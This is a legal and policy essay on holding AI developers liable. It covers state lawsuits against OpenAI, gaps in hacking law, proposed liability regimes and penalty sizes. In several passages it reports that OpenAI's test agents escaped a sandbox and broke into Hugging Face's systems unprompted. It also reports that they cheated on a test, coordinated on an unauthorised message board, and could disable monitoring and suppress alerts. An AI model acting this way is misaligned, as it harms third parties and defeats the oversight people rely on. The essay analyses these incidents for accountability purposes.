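On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The injunction would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the motion cites a series of break-ins by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In the motion, Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI's leaders have in effect endorsed the request, because they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

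A federal judge had sent the suit back to state court earlier in September after finding no federal jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). No ruling on the injunction appears in news coverage up to early December.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. They accuse it of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said it would work with the states on industry-wide policy.

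None of these states has charged OpenAI with a crime, although some scholars want states to prosecute companies more often. Braman, Gabaldon and Cho (2025), in *Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, argue that federal oversight of companies is collapsing while the Supreme Court increasingly blocks state regulation, and that state criminal law is largely safe from the Court's interference. They would require a company that is convicted or enters a deferred prosecution agreement to do all its business in the state through a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. That remedy would change little at OpenAI, whose main for-profit company is already a public benefit corporation.

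### Why the federal hacking law fits badly

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI telling them to.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access allowed. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites a Justice Department rule that prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised.

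Suppose an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to complete a work task. The employee would have known the access was unauthorised and would have acted within the scope of their job, at least partly to benefit OpenAI. Both the employee and OpenAI would then be guilty, even if OpenAI had forbidden hacking.

If an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the access is just as unauthorised as if an employee had done it, but no employee carried it out. Respondeat superior attributes a human employee's state of mind to the company, and no established rule does the same for software. The charge therefore fails, however serious the break-in, unless prosecutors can find someone at OpenAI who knew about the access and intended it.

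Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described this gap at a Senate hearing. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment containing a confession. This is a good argument that the conduct was serious, but not that current law covers it, because the reports read that way only after the replacement.

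Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the law as it stands. He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to apply to all technologies alike.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, thinks that only the company with the first incident could say it did not know its agents were capable of such a thing. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju considers another one "at a minimum knowing".

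Kajunju is right that a developer can no longer call a break-in by its agents unforeseeable. But the Justice Department's rule requires something closer to knowing that an agent is inside a particular company's computers without permission. Knowing only that agents sometimes hack looks more like recklessness, a lower standard. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger if staff had seen a break-in under way and let it continue. Prosecutors would need internal records to show that, as Tokson said of the Florida case.

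Johnson's other interviewees suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat such hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice, or that victims could sue. Hugging Face did not sue. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* points out that the company instead partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. If other victims reason the same way, private lawsuits will do little to deter break-ins, and enforcement will fall mostly to governments.

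### California's suit and its earlier deal with OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on November 16, 2026. His two main claims, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, are that OpenAI's way of developing models is a public nuisance (roughly, conduct that endangers the public at large) and that its safety promises were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

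A civil suit avoids most of the difficulty with the hacking law. California does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in, or prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Bonta does allege a more general kind of knowledge, saying that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight. He also says there have been 80 known loss-of-control incidents, though the coverage does not explain what they were.

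OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the break-in it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions.

Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. In Werle's model of corporate cooperation, which he did not apply to AI, a company reports its own misconduct only if doing so hurts it less than staying silent. Cruise got credit from prosecutors for publishing its internal investigation. If OpenAI's reports mainly help the states suing it, other developers may publish less.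 But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the full extent of the problem, and a company should not be able to escape liability by disclosing part of it.

Bonta already had an agreement with OpenAI. In 2025 the company needed California and Delaware to accept its restructuring, and both states negotiated safety commitments first. Bonta's agreement was binding and provided for an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

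OpenAI changed how it was run to get state law enforcement officials to approve its restructuring, which resembles what Garrett calls structural reform. But the states had not accused OpenAI of a crime. OpenAI admitted nothing and paid no fine, and prosecutors had no suspended charge to revive if it broke its word. The states also gave up most of their leverage when they approved the restructuring. The committee is internal, and Garrett thought even outside monitors were too close to the companies that hired them.

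The break-in happened within a year of the deal. One incident can't show that the committee was useless, since nobody knows what it prevented. Some critics had wanted Bonta to reopen the deal before July. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) called for this in May on behalf of more than 50 organisations, though mainly because they thought the deal failed to protect the charitable mission of OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

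If California or Florida wins, a judge will be able to order reforms and check whether OpenAI carries them out. Garrett wanted judges to oversee deferred prosecution agreements in this way, but appeals courts have since ruled that they mostly can't. On this one point, the civil suits could achieve more than the criminal settlements he studied, unless the states settle first on terms like those of 2025.

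### Are AI developers too big to jail?

HSBC admitted its crimes, but prosecutors chose not to seek a conviction. Showing that an AI developer is too big to jail in the same sense would require a crime that prosecutors could prove and evidence that they held back because of the company's size. The Hugging Face case lacks a provable crime. Cruise admitted a crime, but the reasons prosecutors published for its deferred prosecution agreement were its cooperation, its reforms and the seriousness of the offence. They did not mention harm to the economy or the industry.

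That could change as the economy comes to depend more on AI developers. A newspaper column on Magzter warned that OpenAI's failure could endanger the part of the US economy that is probably keeping the country out of recession. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from being so large that withdrawing support would be costly for the government. Both pieces are about rescues and subsidies, but the same reasoning could apply to an indictment, especially if a conviction threatened a developer's government contracts.

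The strongest evidence against the idea comes from June 2026, when the Trump administration directed Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, to cut off access to two of its models for users abroad. Condon reports that the administration cited national security and that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the models until July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the government's new powers over model releases as a licensing system in practice.

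The order against Anthropic suggests that the government was willing to hurt a leading AI developer. HSBC's prosecutors worried that a conviction would cost the bank its right to operate in the United States, whereas Anthropic temporarily lost the right to offer its two most advanced models without being convicted or even charged. But the order lasted less than three weeks and punished nobody for past harm, so it is weak evidence of whether federal prosecutors would seek a conviction, which is much harder to undo. It also gave officials the kind of discretion that Garrett objected to in non-prosecution agreements, since they needed neither an admission from the company nor a judge's approval.

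## Proposals for corporate liability for AI, tested against Garrett's findings

When software breaks into a computer or advises a gunman, there may be no guilty employee through whom prosecutors can convict the company. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would solve this by treating some AI systems as employees. In August 2026 Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer who researches AI liability at ERA Cambridge, proposed in Tech Policy Press that failing to prevent harm by an AI system be made a crime. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would use civil law to make developers pay for harm however careful they had been. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a plan for criminal penalties.

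| Proposal | Who is liable | What the prosecutor or victim must prove | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as employee (Diamantis) | A company that controls the system and benefits from it | An ordinary crime or civil wrong, with the state of mind inferred from patterns of harm | No special defence for good safeguards |
| Failure to prevent (Slabe) | The company that developed and deployed the system | The system caused harm above a set threshold | The company proves it took reasonable precautions |
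| Strict liability in tort (Weil) | The developer | The system caused the harm | Being careful is no defence |
| Florida's plan | A company that owns, controls or distributes the system | The system took part in a crime; the plan doesn't say what the company must have known | None announced |

Garrett found that large companies often settled, and that only about a third of settlements came with charges against individuals. The comparisons between his findings and these proposals are this report's, not his.

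### Treating an AI system as an employee

Diamantis deals with the criminal act and the guilty state of mind separately. Companies answer for their employees because they control them and benefit from their work, and *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021) argues that both reasons apply equally to a company's software. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) turns these reasons into a test, under which a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. If the algorithm causes harm, the company would be liable as if a human employee had caused it.

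To attribute a state of mind to a company, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) borrows a theory from philosophy that a person's mind can include things that help them think, such as a calculator. In the same way, a company could sometimes "know" what is on its servers and "intend" what its automated systems decide. Diamantis argues in a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that a company that uses algorithms should be treated as having the same state of mind as one whose employees behave in the same pattern. Suppose a trading program keeps buying shares just before the release of good news that the company already has in confidence. If that record would convince a court that a human trader was using inside information, it would also count against a company that used the program.

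Diamantis thinks the current rule encourages companies to automate too early. Testing software properly takes years, and a company faces less legal risk when software causes the harm than when an employee does.

The Hugging Face break-in shows where Diamantis's approach would help. Respondeat superior requires an employee to act at least partly for the company's benefit, and it's hard to see how OpenAI benefited from agents cheating on its own test. Under Diamantis's approach, the benefit requirement is met if OpenAI benefits from the agents in general, which it does. OpenAI could still argue that it did not control agents that had escaped.

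Slabe objects that a pattern of harm may be difficult to prove. About 700 agents joined the attack, but a court might treat it as a single event. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria for any rule that makes one party answer for harm done by an algorithm, and finds that most available liability models fail them.

His proposal would probably not change how cases end. Prosecutors could already have convicted many of the companies in Garrett's data but chose to settle, so a broader rule would give them more cases to settle. It would also make the lack of individual charges easier to excuse. The public can now ask which employee committed the crime behind a settlement, but if the "employee" is software, there may be nobody to charge.

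### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe models his proposal on a 2023 UK fraud law. That law makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe would replace the underlying crime with harm above a threshold, so prosecutors would not have to show that software had met the legal definition of hacking or fraud. His definition of deployment includes internal use, so it would cover agents that a developer was only testing.

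Because the company holds the evidence, it would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. Slabe expects a prosecution to become a public "trial of the safeguards". But he concedes that "offenses like these rarely produce convictions" and says the purpose is to change how the industry behaves.

The UK fraud offence took effect only in September 2025, so the offence of failing to prevent bribery, in force since 2011, is a better test. By the end of 2023, about ten companies had settled such charges through DPAs, among them Standard Bank, Rolls-Royce and Airbus. Only a handful had been convicted in court. Most of these, including the oil services company Petrofac, had pleaded guilty.

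The best-known trial over a company's safeguards involved Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees that had reported itself. In 2018 a jury decided that its anti-bribery procedures were inadequate. By then the company was dormant and had no money, so the judge imposed no penalty. Skansen was tried while Rolls-Royce was offered an agreement, which is similar to the difference Garrett found in how the United States treats small and large companies.

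UK judges have the power that Garrett wanted for American ones. A DPA takes effect only if a judge finds that it is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The judge gives reasons in open court, and prosecutors normally publish the agreement with a detailed statement of facts, so the public learns much more than it does from most American deals. But no judge is publicly known to have refused a DPA. In the Rolls-Royce case, which covered bribery over more than two decades, Judge Brian Leveson wrote that if such a company escaped prosecution, it was hard to see when any company would be prosecuted. He still approved the agreement, with a 50% discount on the penalty for cooperation.

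The prosecutions of individuals failed. Three people from Sarclad, a steel technology company, and three from Güralp Systems, which makes seismic instruments, stood trial after their employers had signed DPAs. Juries acquitted all six in 2019. That year prosecutors also decided not to charge anyone at Rolls-Royce. Slabe's offence might lead to even fewer cases against individuals, since bribery at least requires a person to pay a bribe.

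Slabe points to an American precedent for punishing poor precautions. It is a federal crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024. But HSBC faced the same kind of charge in 2012 and got a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). A failure-to-prevent offence can therefore lead to a conviction even for a large bank, but prosecutors decide whether it does. If Congress adopted the offence Slabe proposes without the UK's rules on judicial approval of DPAs, it would omit the part of the British system that most clearly addresses Garrett's criticisms.

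### Strict liability

Weil compares advanced AI development to keeping wild animals. The owner of a tiger pays for any injury it causes, no matter how strong the cage was. Under the same rule, a victim of an AI system would have to prove only that the system caused the harm.

That would remove a serious obstacle. After a robot killed Wanda Holbrook at a car-parts plant in 2015, her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis notes that her husband had to identify an earlier careless act that led to her death, and could not just argue that one of the companies had killed her. Four years after her death, none of the companies had settled.

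But even under strict liability, a victim must know whose system was responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that sends out a swarm of agents to speed up the internet connection. The agents, which run on models from several companies, end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company will admit that its model made the decision. The other three proposals would face the same difficulty, since each has to connect the harm to a particular company.

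Tort claims never lead to criminal charges, and most end in settlements with confidential terms. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks after its self-driving test car killed her in 2018. That outcome is a failure by Garrett's standards but not necessarily by Weil's, because Weil mainly wants to compensate victims and make developers bear the cost of their risks. Prosecutors also can't bargain away a victim's claim. The weakness of tort liability is that the victim may not want to sue, as Hugging Face didn't.

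In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes extending strict liability to criminal law, with offences that developers could commit by causing public harm or systemic risk. Slabe rejects this for serious crimes, arguing that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He also notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

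### Florida's plan

Uthmeier's plan would apply to any company with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, the penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's business in Florida. The legislature is unlikely to consider it before March 2027.

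*Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (The Capitolist, 2026) reported that Uthmeier's office announced the plan without releasing a full bill or specifying what prosecutors would have to prove about a company's knowledge or intent. The bill's reach depends largely on that requirement. If the bill required no knowledge, a developer could be guilty whenever a user got its chatbot to help with a crime, even if its safeguards were excellent. Under the usual rule for aiding a crime, prosecutors would have to show that the company meant the crime to succeed.

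The usual rule for holding a company criminally liable is hard to satisfy. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* illustrates this with UPS and FedEx, which federal prosecutors accused of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. UPS settled for $40 million. FedEx went to trial, and the government dropped the case after four days. The judge had doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended their distribution. An AI developer with a strong defence might still settle, as UPS did, to avoid the risk of a trial.

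Suspension would be a much greater threat than a fine. It would also stop residents and businesses from using the developer's products, and the more of them depend on those products, the more reluctant prosecutors may be to ask for it, which is the same problem that led to the HSBC settlement.

Uthmeier accepts that the state cannot put a company in prison. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that Uthmeier's office is examining how far executives were involved in the way chatbots behave. The plan, as reported, would not create a new offence for executives themselves.

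### Making executives answer for what they could have prevented

Two Supreme Court cases offer a way to do that. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the head of a company that had shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs. Prosecutors did not have to show that he took part in the shipment or knew about it. In 1975 the Court applied the same principle to John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, because rats had infested one of its warehouses. Prosecutors must still show that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and an officer who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

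Applying the rule from United States v. Park to AI would avoid the difficulty of proving intent, which Garrett blames for much of the shortage of individual convictions. But it would not threaten executives with much punishment, since Park was fined only $250. The rule also comes from food and drug law, so Congress would have to write a similar one for AI. Garrett might not support that, because he opposed new crimes of financial negligence for executives.

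One objection to individual liability is that the blame may fall on junior staff. When Uber's car killed Herzberg, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but not the company or its engineers. The only Boeing defendant to stand trial was a pilot. The Park rule is better in this respect because it applies to people with authority. A safety researcher who warned about a system but couldn't stop its release would not be guilty under it.

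A rule like Park's could also punish executives for harm they had no way to prevent. Developers don't fully understand how their models will behave, so a chief executive could plausibly say that nobody knew how to stop a particular action. This argument is strong when the behaviour was new but weaker after a warning, because an executive who cannot make a system safe can usually delay using it. Congress could limit the offence to kinds of harm that the developer had already seen or that outside testers had reported. That would protect executives from blame for real surprises, but it might discourage them from commissioning tests.

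### Monitors, publication and public benefit corporations

Garrett wanted monitors to be more common and to answer to a judge. A monitor at a bank checks transactions and compliance procedures. At an AI developer, a monitor would need to test unreleased models, read training run records and work out what thousands of AI agents had done.

The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research have shown that outsiders can do some of this. Their investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. But METR has also described such work as complex and expensive. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for developers or depend on developers for access. A judge who appointed a monitor would have to ask about those ties, and should probably make the developer pay into a court-controlled fund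 instead of hiring the monitor directly.

Publication also needs some adjustment, because a monitor's full report might show attackers how to get around a developer's security. That is a reason to withhold technical details, but not the terms of the settlement, how the fine was calculated, or the monitor's verdict on whether the company kept its promises.

Braman and colleagues would require offenders to establish a public benefit corporation, usually as a new subsidiary. Its charter would contain specific commitments related to the crime, require reporting on them, and give the state's attorney general power to enforce them. In one of their hypothetical examples, executives at a self-driving car company lie about its software's safety. The new charter would require the company to publish incident data, pay for independent safety research and meet testing standards stricter than the federal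 minimum.

Public benefit corporation status alone would add nothing at OpenAI, which already had it when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders also have difficulty holding an ordinary public benefit corporation to its purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. The useful parts of the proposal are therefore the charter's specific commitments and the attorney general's power to enforce them, and a state could put both in an ordinary settlement.

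Creating a subsidiary for each state also suits an AI developer poorly. A polluter's subsidiary could clean up its plants in one state, but a chatbot company's Florida subsidiary would sell access to a model the parent trained elsewhere. The commitments would have to bind the parent to make the model safer.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a developer saves $400 million by skipping safeguards and has a 20% chance of being caught. To deter the developer, the expected penalty must exceed $400 million, so the penalty itself must exceed $2 billion ($400 million ÷ 0.2). If settlements halve penalties, as the Rolls-Royce agreement did, the penalty before the discount must exceed $4 billion. With the 75% discount available under the US Criminal Division's 2025 policy, it would have to exceed $8 billion.

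These figures are invented, and McAdams's objection that nobody knows the real chance of detection applies to AI as well. But the calculation shows how much that chance matters:

| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed | Starting figure if settlements halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 50% | $800 million | $1.6 billion |
| 80% | $500 million | $1 billion |

Current AI laws set much lower limits on penalties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, so a court would have to find at least 2,000 violations to reach $2 billion.

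The EU AI Act allows larger fines. For providers of general-purpose AI models, the limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would reach $2 billion only for a developer with a turnover of about $67 billion. If the developer in the example had a turnover of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, which would deter it only if the chance of being caught was above two in three. If a settlement halved the fine to $300 million, skipping the safeguards would be profitable even if the developer was certain to be caught.

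A developer could also owe private damages, to which neither limit applies, and a court could order it to give up its profits under other laws. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, because no victim could collect adequate compensation after the catastrophe itself.

Requiring developers to report incidents could reduce the penalty needed by raising the chance of detection. If that chance rose from 20% to 80%, the necessary penalty would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. But a developer that reports pays the $500 million for certain. If it stays silent and still has only a 20% chance of being caught, its expected cost is $100 million plus a fifth of any extra penalty for concealment. Reporting is cheaper only if that extra penalty exceeds $2 billion. SB 53 caps the penalty for failing to report an incident at $1 million.

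The reporting duty also covers few incidents. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law applies only to incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running in July. The Hugging Face break-in therefore didn't have to be reported, and the public first heard about it from the victim.
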